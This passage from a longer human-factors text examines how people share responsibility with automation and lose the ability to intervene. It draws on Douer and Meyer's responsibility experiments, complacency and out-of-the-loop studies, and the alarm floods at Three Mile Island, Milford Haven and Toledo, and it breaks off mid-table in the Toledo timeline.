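In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer tested the model in two experiments at Tel Aviv University. In the first, 60 students, most of them from the engineering faculty, acted as factory inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle on a screen, and defective items tended to be longer than intact ones. A red or green square showed how an automatic classifier had judged the item. Participants gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

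The experimenters controlled how well participants could do the task by changing how much the lengths overlapped. Half the participants had a sensitivity (*d′*) of 1 and the other half had a sensitivity of 2.3. Every participant did 100 trials with a classifier that had a *d′* of 1 and 100 with a classifier that had a *d′* of 2.3. The first 50 trials with each classifier were mainly for practice.

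In the second experiment, 30 students with a *d′* of 1 used two classifiers with a *d′* of 2.3. One classifier had a threshold that suited the participants' payoffs. The other had a much more cautious threshold, so it flagged 99.6% of the defective items but also 65% of the intact ones, and its red light was right only about half the time.

Douer and Meyer compared the *theoretical* share, which a perfectly rational person would have, with the *measured* share, which they calculated from participants' decisions. They also took a *subjective* measure by asking participants to rate their own contribution from 1 to 7.

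| Experiment | Person's *d′* | Classifier's *d′* | Classifier's threshold | Theoretical share | Measured share | Own rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Matched | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.3 | Matched | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 1 | Matched | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | Matched | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.3 | Matched | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.3 | Much more cautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

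The share rose and fell as the model predicted. Participants relied less on the weaker classifier and much less on the cautious one, even though the cautious one was as sensitive as its counterpart. The model was badly wrong only about weak participants with a strong, matched classifier. It predicted a share of 12% for them, but they took 46% in the first experiment and 43% in the second. Douer and Meyer conclude that these participants overestimated their own ability.

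Their extra influence made the results worse. In the first experiment, the weak participants and the strong classifier together achieved a *d′* of 2.0, while the classifier alone achieved 2.3. The participants would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the coloured square.

Douer and Meyer report a correlation of 0.98 between the theoretical and measured shares. This figure comes from only six averages and mostly shows that the model put them in roughly the right order. A correlation this high is compatible with an error of more than 30 percentage points when a weak supervisor works with strong automation, the case that matters most to someone designing a supervisory job.

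Participants' ratings of their own contribution also correlated strongly with the measured shares (0.94). But a statistical analysis suggested that they based these ratings mainly on how good they thought the classifier was, and less on what they had actually contributed. A supervisor with a false impression of the automation's quality could therefore misjudge their own influence.

The task was much easier to learn from than most supervisory work. Participants found out after every trial whether they had been right, and 40% of the items were defective. Plant operators see serious faults far less often, and after a precautionary shutdown they may never find out whether it was necessary.

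### A dairy operator with no influence

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to an Israeli dairy. The dairy has 30 milk containers, and when a sensor indicates that one is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, an electrical fault makes a sensor report that a container is empty when it still holds milk. If the operator flushes that container, the dairy loses an average of 5,040 shekels. The operator can look inside first, but this takes 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels if the container turns out to be empty.

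Each container produces 4.8 correct alerts a day, so 99.975% of alerts are correct. The operators estimated that their own judgment of whether a container was empty was right nine times out of ten. Even when an operator thinks a container still holds milk, the alert is correct about 99.8% of the time. The expected loss from obeying it is about 11 shekels, compared with about 748 shekels for going to look. The cheapest policy is therefore to obey every alert, and an operator who does so has a causal share of 0.

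Douer and colleagues then asked five employees to judge an operator in three imaginary incidents. In the first, the operator obeyed a false alert and the dairy lost 10,000 shekels. The control-room operator who took part thought the operator in the incident had little responsibility for the loss. The shift supervisor thought he was fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar ratings. In the third incident, the operator doubted a correct alert and went to check, which cost 750 shekels. Most of the employees thought he had acted properly, but the supervisor, the finance chief and the production worker still held him responsible for the loss. An operator at this dairy might therefore be held responsible for a loss whether he obeys an alert or checks it first.

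Douer and colleagues compare these judgements to the "fundamental attribution error", the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. They describe the five employees' answers as anecdotal.

There are possible explanations other than bias. In the first incident, the shift supervisor had filled the container half an hour before the alert, and a full container lasts about four hours. Anyone who knew this had good reason to doubt the alert, and the supervisor who took part in the study objected that the operator had not called his colleague to ask. The calculation assumes that the operator's own judgement is right nine times in ten on average, so it doesn't account for what he could have found out that morning. The share of 0 also applies to a policy for handling about 144 alerts a day, while the employees were judging the response to one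 alert.

The evidence that people hold others more responsible than themselves is also less clear than the dairy study suggests. Douer and colleagues say the laboratory experiments showed the same tendency, but when Douer and Meyer reported those experiments, they concluded that participants rated another person's responsibility much like their own. The original ratings for another person were one to two points higher in every condition. Douer and Meyer rescaled both sets before comparing them, in case people used the two scales differently, and this may have removed a real difference.

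The dairy study cannot separate the effect of watching from the effect of having something at stake, because the operator would get the blame for a mistake and the production worker would have extra cleaning to do. An experiment can hold such interests constant. In *Judging One’s Own or Another Person’s Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2020) had participants come to the laboratory in pairs. One of them, the "actor", performed the task, so Douer and Meyer could compare how users and observers judge the same person's responsibility and abilities.

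### Influence without competence

An operator who tosses a coin each time and acts only if it lands heads has a share of 1, the highest possible. The alarm does not help predict the toss, so the formula attributes every action entirely to the operator.

The same problem affects less extreme cases. The operator in the worked example did not act on 20 of the alarms. She did an excellent job if all 20 were false, but may have allowed 20 accidents if they were all real. Her share is 0.23 either way, because the calculation uses the alarms and her actions but not the true state of the plant.

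The ResQu share therefore measures influence, not competence. An overloaded operator who cannot interpret the alarms might obey all of them and have a share of 0, or guess and have a share near 1. Anyone using the measure to assess a job should also check how often the person's decisions are right.

The model also leaves out time. A driver with two seconds to respond to a takeover request has the same theoretical share as one with thirty, if their *d′* and everything else in the model are the same. Douer and Meyer suggest extending the model to include how fast information arrives and how much a person can process. Without such an extension, the model cannot represent lack of time, which is the main difficulty for a driver who has to take over in a hurry.

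Another assumption is that the system is stable, so that the probabilities do not change and can be estimated from a long record. But supervisors change as their skills fade and their attention drifts. Douer and Meyer propose recalculating the share at intervals, which is practical if the person makes dozens of decisions a day but not for an emergency shutdown that happens once in ten years. If the records contain no shutdown, the entropy of the action is 0 and the formula divides zero by zero.

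The assumption of a rational user is less of a problem because it affects only the theoretical share. Anyone with suitable records can calculate a measured share without that assumption.

An average can also hide a sudden change in influence. For most of a Level 3 journey, the car does all the driving, so the driver's share is close to 0, but it may be close to 1 in the few seconds after a takeover request because the driver's steering determines where the car goes.

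Investigators judging a single event need a different measure. Douer and Meyer describe one by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, which gives a person a responsibility of 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would have made the person's action decisive. Suppose an operator closes a valve that an automatic trip was about to close anyway. Her action would have been decisive if the trip had been out of service, which is one change, so her responsibility is 1/2. With two independent trips ready to act, it would be 1/3. Douer and Meyer rejected this measure for designing systems because it requires a known set of actions and a known outcome, while designers must consider a range of possible events. Investigators usually have more of this information.

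### Counting the safe moves that remain

Traffic is another difficulty for the ResQu model because vehicles and pedestrians continually limit one another's choices. *Feasible action-space reduction* (FeAR) measures these limits directly. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (2023) introduced it for a simple world in which everyone moves between squares on a grid. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to continuous movement.

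A road user's *feasible action space* consists of all the ways they could speed up, slow down or turn over a short period without hitting anything, given what everyone else is doing. To find out how much a lorry affects a car, one first works out how many safe options the car would have if the lorry did what people normally expect, such as keeping its speed and direction. George and colleagues call this expected action the *move de rigueur*. One then works out how many safe options the car has given what the lorry actually does. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the measure is:

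FeAR = (safe options after the expected move − safe options after the actual move) / safe options after the expected move

The result is limited to values from −1 to 1. A positive score means that the lorry has taken options away from the car, which George and colleagues call "assertive", and a score of 1 means that it has left the car with no safe option. A negative score means that the lorry has given the car more options, which they call "courteous".

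In their first example, a robot makes a U-turn across a pedestrian's path, and the pedestrian slows down to let it pass. The robot leaves the pedestrian with 30% fewer safe options than if it had kept going straight, so its score is 0.3. By slowing down, the pedestrian gives the robot 10% more options and scores −0.1. In another example, one road user accelerates towards another from behind. The one in front can no longer slow down safely and loses half of their options, so the one behind scores 0.5.

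The score does not depend on how the affected person responds. The road user behind scores 0.5 whether or not the one in front escapes, so the measure covers near misses as well as collisions. Braking can also score worse than accelerating, even though slowing down seems considerate. When two paths cross, someone who brakes may block the crossing for longer, while someone who accelerates gets out of the way. In one such case, George and colleagues calculated 0.1 for braking and −0.2 for accelerating.

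The score depends heavily on which move is chosen as the expected one. A pedestrian who steps aside is courteous if people expected her to walk straight on, but scores 0 if they expected her to step aside. Investigators would therefore have to agree on what each driver should have done before using the measure to assess a collision, and this may be the point in dispute.

The measure can also miss influence that several road users have together. Suppose two vehicles accelerate towards a stationary one from opposite sides. If either had stayed where it was, the other would still have hit the stationary vehicle. Each therefore scores 0, even though together they left it no safe option. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) addresses this by calculating scores for groups and then ranking the members by their influence.

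George and colleagues tested the measure on simulated encounters that treat each road user as a single moving point, so it does not divide responsibility between a car's automation and the driver who supervises it. An investigator could still use the feasible action space to compare the safe manoeuvres available when a takeover request sounded with those available ten seconds earlier. If most were already gone by the time of the request, the driver had little chance of preventing a crash. The comparison would overstate what the driver could do, because it counts every safe manoeuvre the car could physically make, including those that someone who has just looked up would not think of in time.

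## How watching automation weakens the ability to step in

A supervisor who is able to take over at the start of a shift or journey may be much less able an hour later, even if nothing has gone wrong. Suppose an automatic controller has held the level in a tank steady all morning. The board operator finds the level correct at every check and has other jobs to do, so checks less often and soon knows only what the tank was doing some time ago. Over the following months, the controller makes all the adjustments and the operator gets out of practice. When a valve sticks, the operator has an outdated picture of the process and has lost some of the skill needed to control it.

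Much the same happens in a car. A driver using a Level 2 feature on a clear road sees at every glance that the car is centered in its lane, and starts looking at a phone. Within seconds, the driver no longer knows which vehicles are alongside.

These changes happen at different speeds. Attention can drift within minutes. A mental picture goes out of date in seconds on a busy road, but may last for hours in a slow process. Skill fades over months or years, so researchers can observe the effects of lost attention in an afternoon's experiment but learn little about lost skill.

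### Four explanations for a bad response

Researchers have four terms for what goes wrong when people supervise automation. The terms overlap, but each leads to different predictions.

*Vigilance decline* is a fall in people's ability to detect rare signals the longer they watch. Bainbridge relied on research in which visual monitoring deteriorated after about half an hour. *Complacency* means checking automation too little because it has seemed to work well. *Automation bias* means using the automation's output instead of examining the evidence. It causes errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because no warning appeared, and errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. The *out-of-the-loop problem* is the loss of awareness and skill in someone who watches a process and no longer controls it.

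| Explanation | When it predicts trouble | What a loud and accurate alarm would do |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decline | Late in a long watch, even if the person has no other work | Solve most of the problem |
| Complacency | After a run of good performance, especially when other tasks compete for attention | Solve most of the problem, unless the person comes to rely on an alarm that then fails |
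| Automation bias | When the automation is silent or wrong, even if the correct reading is on the screen | Prevent omissions, but not the acceptance of other bad advice |
| Out-of-the-loop problem | After the person has noticed the failure and has to act | Start the response sooner, without restoring awareness or skill |

A takeover request in a car is an alarm of this kind, so it helps least with the out-of-the-loop problem.

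### Why consistent automation gets less attention

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested whether people miss more failures when automation behaves consistently. In four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulation, forty participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while a computer looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. The computer caught the same proportion of malfunctions throughout for some participants, while for others the proportion switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with consistent automation were much worse than the others at noticing malfunctions that the computer had missed.

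*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail an experiment of this design with 24 participants. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block, each a shift in the pointer of one of four meters. The computer caught either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%) of them, and participants had ten seconds to spot each of the others. They knew that the computer was imperfect and that they had to catch what it missed, but they were told to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks.

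The two groups started with similar detection rates. After the fourth block, participants with variable automation detected more than 80% of the malfunctions the computer missed, while detection in the constant group stayed low. In the last 20 minutes, the computer stopped detecting any malfunctions. The constant group then improved but still did not reach the level of the variable group.

Surprisingly, whether the constant automation was good or bad made no significant difference. People whose computer missed seven malfunctions in every block did no better than people whose computer missed two, though a modest difference could easily go undetected with so few participants. Parasuraman and colleagues' explanation was that people who repeatedly see the same behaviour form a fixed view of the automation early and stop revising it.

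The 1993 paper also tested people whose only task was monitoring. They detected failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. If vigilance decline alone caused the effect, they would have shown it too, so competition between tasks seems to have been essential. But the sessions lasted only half an hour, so the result is weak evidence about how well people monitor late in a night shift. Researchers have repeatedly observed vigilance decline in other supervisory tasks, including industrial process control and semi-automated train operation.

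### When looking away is reasonable

Looking less often at reliable equipment may be a sensible use of attention rather than a fault of character. But according to Parasuraman and colleagues, the manual that NASA used to classify aviation incidents defined complacency as a form of self-satisfaction based on an unjustified assumption that all is well.

Suppose a controller fails once in 1,000 hours and each look at it takes two seconds. An operator who looks once a minute will spend more than 33 hours looking at it for each failure found. The same attention would probably prevent more trouble on equipment that fails every week. If the controller becomes ten times more reliable, each failure found will take ten times as many hours of looking, and the operator will have more reason to attend to something else.

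How often the operator *needs* to look depends on how quickly a failure becomes harmful. If harm takes more than ten minutes to develop, a look every ten minutes may be enough, and this takes a little over three hours in 1,000. If harm takes ten seconds, the operator has to look at least every ten seconds, which takes 200 hours in 1,000, a fifth of all working time, for one controller. Few people could keep this up alongside other work. A checking schedule that uses attention well on average can therefore leave the operator almost certain to miss the failure that matters.

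Experience is also a poor guide to rare failures. A driver who has used a feature for 300 hours without a failure can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about one in 100 hours. The driver may well feel that the feature has proved much more reliable than that. A feature that has worked perfectly on dry motorways may also perform worse in spray or at roadworks.

The laboratory evidence does not fully support the view that people look away from automation to do better on other tasks. In the 1992 experiment, participants with constant automation missed more malfunctions but were not significantly better at tracking or fuel management. Either the benefit was too small to detect, or paying less attention to the gauges did not help them with the other tasks.

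### Why people are slow after they notice

A person controlling a process by hand acts and sees the result many times a minute, so they quickly notice when the process starts to respond differently. Someone who only watches can't check the process this way. Barry Strauch's 2017 tribute to Bainbridge describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected system failures better when controlling the system by hand than when monitoring an automated one.

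In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, and varied how much control each person kept. When the expert system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. Those who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the loss most likely came from a shift from active to passive processing, since people can accept a route they are given without understanding the options as they would have to if they worked it out themselves.

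A more recent experiment, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), measured the delay in 204 students acting as air traffic controllers. They had to prevent conflicts, in which two aircraft would pass too close to each other. For half the students, the automation highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the student decided whether they would conflict and what to do. For the other half, the automation found conflicts and resolved them by sending one aircraft higher. Over three half-hour scenarios, both kinds of automation dealt correctly with 24 of the 30 conflicts and missed the same six.

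In simulated air traffic control, students whose automation normally resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the ones it missed, but they were not significantly less likely to resolve them. That delay might not matter in a process where trouble develops over an hour. A car at 120 km/h travels 400 metres in 12 seconds, although the delay may not be exactly the same in driving.

The students had just spent about an hour judging pairs of aircraft and another half-hour controlling traffic by hand, so their skills were fresh. The delay therefore most likely came from what they were attending to and how well they understood the traffic. Operators whose skills had faded would have an additional problem.

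Griffiths and colleagues also paused the task every three minutes and asked the students to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. For each point a student's workload rating rose above their own average, the student was 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict that the automation then missed. The figure for fatigue was 1.40. High workload, as well as boredom, can therefore lead a supervisor to miss a failure.

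The trust results are harder to reconcile with complacency. A student whose trust rose by a point was 1.36 times more likely to resolve a missed conflict. An earlier study of the more highly automated condition, by members of the same team, found that rising trust slowed people's responses, but the 2025 experiment did not reproduce this. Trust may sometimes reflect a better understanding of when the automation works. If so, telling supervisors to trust it less might not help them catch its failures.

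### How skill fades

A person can regain awareness given time to look around, but recovering a lost skill takes practice. Automation can take away practice in both manual control and diagnosis. Drivers judge closing speeds less often if the car brakes and steers on every motorway journey, and operators diagnose fewer faults when a program does it for them.

A few minutes without practice do not seem to harm manual performance. In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of three flight tasks for ten minutes and then returned it to manual control. They repeated this four times and found no significant loss of performance after the switch back. Each group had only six people, and the breaks were too short to show how an operator would perform after leaving a task to the automation for two years.

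The argument on that question rests more on what people know about practice in general, and on Bainbridge's observations of operators, than on these laboratory studies. It also applies to some people more than others. An experienced driver who buys an automated car has years of manual driving to draw on, but someone who learns to drive in such a car may never acquire the same skill. Operators who join a highly automated plant may also never learn to run it manually, unless simulator training teaches them.

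### Does more automation make failures worse?

If passive supervision weakens the ability to step in, people should cope worse with a failure when the automation had been doing more of the work. Researchers compare systems by their *degree of automation*. They divide the work into four stages, which are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree is higher if the automation covers later stages or does more within a stage. A screen that highlights a rising tank level has a lower degree of automation than a program that also closes the inlet valve.

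In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues compare the expected trade-off to felling trees, where a taller tree falls harder. More automation should improve performance and reduce workload while the automation works, but make performance worse when it fails. Three of them and a colleague tested this in 2014 by combining 18 experiments. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by each measure, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the measure rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means that it fell with every step.

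| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages point in the expected direction. The method uses rankings, so it does not show how large the effects were. Results also differed between experiments. Of the 11 that measured situation awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. One of the two that found a gain was Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), in which 30 people worked with various levels of automation on a simulated control task.

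The trade-off looked steepest in six experiments comparing automation that only informs the person with automation that also selects or carries out an action. The correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Only two of the six had measured manual performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is weak evidence for a sharp boundary between the two kinds of automation. If the boundary is real, driving features that steer and brake are on the riskier side.

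### What happened with trained nuclear crews

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same predictions with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of computer support. Their situation awareness *increased* with the degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning found neither the expected reduction in workload nor the expected decline in performance when something failed.

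Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, because the failure in the experiment was a valve that did not close, while the computerised procedures kept working. More help from a working system might well make a faulty valve easier to deal with. They also objected that awareness was measured by asking operators which plant parameters were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment had only eight crews in each condition, so it might have missed a real decline in performance, and it did not measure routine performance. The operators also reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties with more automation.

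These objections weaken the study's conclusion, some more than others. A small sample could hide a decline in performance, but it does not readily explain why awareness rose, so the objection to the measure matters more for that result. The distinction between a failed process and failed automation is also less clear in practice. A faulty sensor can cause automation to act wrongly even when its software works as designed, and the operator has to deal with the result either way.

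Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) also reviewed four nuclear simulator studies in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. In one of them, from 2009, automation took a plant from cold start-up to half power, and operators helped when systems failed. The researchers searched the data for signs that operators had fallen out of the loop and found 17 probable cases, but after experts examined these, the researchers concluded that performance had not declined as expected. In another study, from 2002, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting awareness, workload or the handling of failures. Most participants in that study were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone.

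A third study raised doubts about the concept of a level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to rank six realistic scenarios by their level of automation, using records of what the controllers, protection systems and operators had done. They could get almost any ranking, depending on which reasonable calculation they used. In a working plant, many automatic devices act at once and the amount they do depends on the task, so "more automation" may not have a single meaning.

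### Plant crews and ordinary drivers

Jamieson and Skraaning argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from one may not predict performance in the other. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, collects data from licensed operators and novices and considers each source to have strengths and weaknesses. Students are available in large numbers, and an experimenter can control almost everything they see. Licensed crews are scarce, but they know the process, follow procedures and can correct one another.

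The failures also differ, because automation fails at random in most laboratory tasks but often in a pattern in real work. Laboratory participants can learn only how often it fails, whereas an operator may know that a level sensor is inaccurate during start-up and watch it more closely then. Such knowledge could allow an expert to look away safely for most of a shift, which a student with an hour's training cannot do.

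Given this disagreement, plant designers should not assume that every increase in automation reduces a trained crew's awareness, or that training makes a crew immune to that loss. The crews in the 2020 study were carrying out procedures, which kept them occupied with the process, and people in a simulator generally expect something to happen. The result is weak evidence about a lone operator in the sixth quiet hour of a night shift.

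Like the students, drivers usually lack the colleagues, procedures and training that may have protected the nuclear crews, though most have far more practice at driving than the students had at air traffic control. Drivers also see failures much less often. Participants in the 1992 experiment faced at least two missed malfunctions every ten minutes, and the students in 2025 had one about every 15 minutes. A driver may go for months without one, so complacency has much longer to develop.

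Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found drivers glanced away from the road markedly more with partial automation, while others did not. The findings on mental workload are also mixed.

### Ability changes while the role stays the same

An employer or licensing authority usually assesses a person's ability before the work begins, through a training record, an examination or a driving test. The person's duty and authority are also fixed in advance, but their ability keeps changing afterwards.

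On the ten-point scale used earlier for illustration, an operator might start a shift with duty, authority and ability all at 8, which satisfies Flemisch and colleagues' rule. After five quiet hours of attending to other things, the operator's ability to deal with a sudden fault might be 5. The operator is still responsible for the unit and still allowed to shut it down, so the role now breaks the rule, even though the job description has not changed. A driver's ability can fall in the same way in the first half-hour of a journey.

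A supervisor may not notice that their ability to take over is weakening, because nothing tests it while the automation works. It is tested when the automation fails and the supervisor has to rely on whatever ability is left.

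## Plant operators with authority and too many alarms

A supervisor can lose touch with the process on a very busy shift as well as on a quiet one. During a plant upset, hundreds of alarms can keep even an alert operator who is watching the screens from working out what has gone wrong and whether to shut the unit down.

### How one fault sets off hundreds of alarms

Most alarms are tied to a single measurement. Engineers choose a limit for a temperature, for example, and when the temperature crosses it, the control system sounds a tone and adds a line to a list. This works well for an isolated fault, but the variables in a process plant depend on one another, so a fault that affects one usually affects others.

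If the pump that supplies cooling water to the top of a distillation tower fails, less vapour condenses, and the pressure in the tower rises past its limit. The drum that collects the condensed liquid runs low, and the pump that draws from it triggers a low-flow alarm. The next unit receives too little feed, and its temperatures start to climb. A relief valve opens, and the flow to the flare sets off another alarm. All of these alarms are accurate, and all of them come from one failed pump. The same alarm may also sound repeatedly if a measurement hovers around its limit.

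The alarm list is usually in chronological order, which can differ from the order of cause and effect. A fast pressure sensor with a tight limit may trigger an alarm before a slow temperature sensor right beside the fault. Some causes never appear on the list. At Toledo, the day shift had closed a valve below the tower, and the night shift did not know. The tower overflowed that evening, and the CSB concluded that the closed valve made it overflow sooner and left the operators less time to respond.

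An operator can therefore understand less despite having more data. In the entropy measure that Douer and Meyer use, an alarm that always follows another has a conditional entropy of 0 once the first has sounded. Twenty such alarms contain no more information than one, but an operator who doesn't know this has to look at all twenty.

An alarm list also encourages operators to start with the wrong question. *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems* (Rasmussen and Goodstein, 1987) ranks an operator's priorities in a major disturbance. The operator should first consider the consequences for safety and production, and judge whether to move the plant to a safer state such as standby or emergency shutdown. The operator should then consider whether other equipment can make up for what has failed. Finding the physical root cause generally has the lowest priority, although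 knowing it may help the operator understand the situation. An alarm list gives details about individual pieces of equipment, so an operator who works through it line by line begins with the root cause and may never consider whether to stop the plant.

### How many alarms are too many

Industry guidance usually defines an alarm flood as more than ten alarms reaching one operator in ten minutes. The main documents are ISA 18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation whose 2016 edition CSB used in its Toledo investigation, and publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA). The international standard, IEC 62682, was developed from ISA 18.2, and its 2022 edition takes the same approach. The ASM Consortium, a group of companies and universities that studies abnormal situations in plants, has its own guidelines.

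| Alarms per operator in ten minutes | Assessment | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| About 1, as a long-run average | Acceptable | ISA 18.2 |
| About 2, as a long-run average | The most an operator can manage | ISA 18.2 |
| More than 10 | Alarm flood | ISA 18.2, ASM Consortium |
| 20 to 100, after an upset | "Hard to cope with" | EEMUA 191 |
| More than 50, at the peak | The company should assess the effect on operators | ASM Consortium |
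| More than 100, after an upset | "Definitely excessive"; the operator will probably stop using the alarm system | EEMUA 191 |

The limit of ten is a convention, and the rate that overwhelms a particular operator varies with the process, the job and the person.

ISA 18.2 recommends that an alarm system be in flood less than about 1% of the time, measured over at least 30 days. CSB pointed out that 1% of a month is about 7.2 hours. A plant could have one seven-hour flood a month, all on a single shift, and still meet the target.

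Toledo's flood lasted long enough to exceed even this lenient limit. On 20 September, almost 69% of the ten-minute periods at the board had more than ten alarms, compared with 0.7% the day before. One such day pushes a 30-day average above 2%. But a monthly average comes too late to help anyone on shift, and it doesn't measure severity, since a period with 11 alarms counts the same as the worst one that evening, which had 281. The CSB asked the International Society of Automation to add targets for the duration, total alarms and peak alarm rate of individual floods.

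### How a backlog grows

Suppose an operator needs one minute to read an alarm, check the recent trend and decide whether to act. She can just keep up with ten evenly spaced alarms in ten minutes. If 20 arrive in that time, she falls behind by one alarm every minute.

| Alarms in ten minutes | Backlog after 10 minutes | Backlog after 30 minutes | Backlog after 1 hour | Wait for an alarm that arrives after 1 hour |
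|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 12 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 12 minutes |
| 20 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 1 hour |
| 50 | 40 | 120 | 240 | 4 hours |

If 20 alarms arrive every ten minutes and an operator handles them in order, one a minute, after an hour she will be looking at an alarm that arrived half an hour earlier. If the alarms then stopped, she would need another hour to clear the list.

Alarms arrive unevenly, so delays begin below the limit. If they come at random, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of half a minute at five alarms in ten minutes and four and a half minutes at nine. For this operator, the system already breaks down at ten alarms in ten minutes, with no margin for a difficult one.

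Operators also have work other than assessing alarms. One of the Toledo board operators remembered that almost everything was in manual control while alarms were still pouring in. If manual control takes half an operator's time, she can assess only five alarms in ten minutes.

Operators skip and group alarms instead of taking them in order. Someone who recognises the pattern of a failed cooling pump can dismiss twenty alarms at a glance, while someone who has never seen it may spend ten minutes on the first. Priority colours don't always help operators choose. The alarm for a high level in Toledo's fuel gas drum was marked high priority, but CSB found that a board operator didn't radio the workers outside until about seven minutes after it sounded. The console received 55 alarms in that time, and CSB thinks dealing with them probably caused the delay.

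### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve opened as designed to reduce the pressure, but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

The emergency cooling pumps started automatically, and the operators had the authority to slow or stop them but lacked the information to decide well. A light on the panel went out when the relief valve received the signal to close, and the operators mistakenly took this to mean that the valve had closed. No instrument gave the water level in the reactor, so they relied on the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to it. That level was rising, and they had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, so they cut back the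 emergency cooling. The reactor was losing water at the time, and much of the core melted.

The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident reported that more than 100 alarms sounded in the early stages, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two hours behind. The commission also concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

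The flood of alarms made diagnosis harder, but the misleading light and the operators' training better explain why they used their authority to do the wrong thing. Without the alarms, they would still have seen a dark light and a rising level, and their training would still have called for reducing the flow.

### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Staff shut most of them down but kept the catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, running. The outlet valve on one of its vessels was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid filled the vessel and then flowed through the relief system into a drum at the flare. An outlet pipe on the drum broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded at 1.23 p.m., about five hours after the storm.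 The explosion injured 26 people, none of them seriously.

In the last 11 minutes, two operators received 275 alarms, or 25 a minute. This was two and a half times the rate that EEMUA considers definitely excessive. If they had split the alarms evenly, each operator would have had to handle one about every five seconds.

In *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, concluded that too many alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also criticised attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, and display graphics that gave no overview of the process. An overview comparing the vessel's inflow with its outflow could have shown, without any alarm, that liquid was accumulating.

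By the last 11 minutes, the operators had very little chance of finding the closed valve, and the 275 alarms help to explain why they did not recover at the end. But the alarms do not explain why the unit was still running by then. The operators and their managers had had several hours to shut it down, as they had done with other units.

### Toledo, 2022

The CSB traced the events at Toledo minute by minute, which makes the effect of the alarms easier to judge. The trouble on the crude oil unit began in the morning, when a leak forced the emergency shutdown of another unit that normally took the crude unit's naphtha. The naphtha could then go only to storage, through a line with limited capacity. During the day shift, pressure in the crude tower opened relief valves at least 11 times.

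At 4:56 p.m. the night shift cut off all the light crude oil feeding the tower so that it would produce less naphtha. The sudden change upset the tower again and sent a surge of naphtha into the drum at its top.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:40 p.m. | The drum above the crude tower reaches 89% full, up from 47% about five minutes earlier |
| 5:41 p.m. | A board operator opens a valve to send naphtha to a gas treatment plant that the day shift had bypassed |
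| 6:09 p.m. | A tower in that plant overflows through the bypass line into the fuel gas drum |
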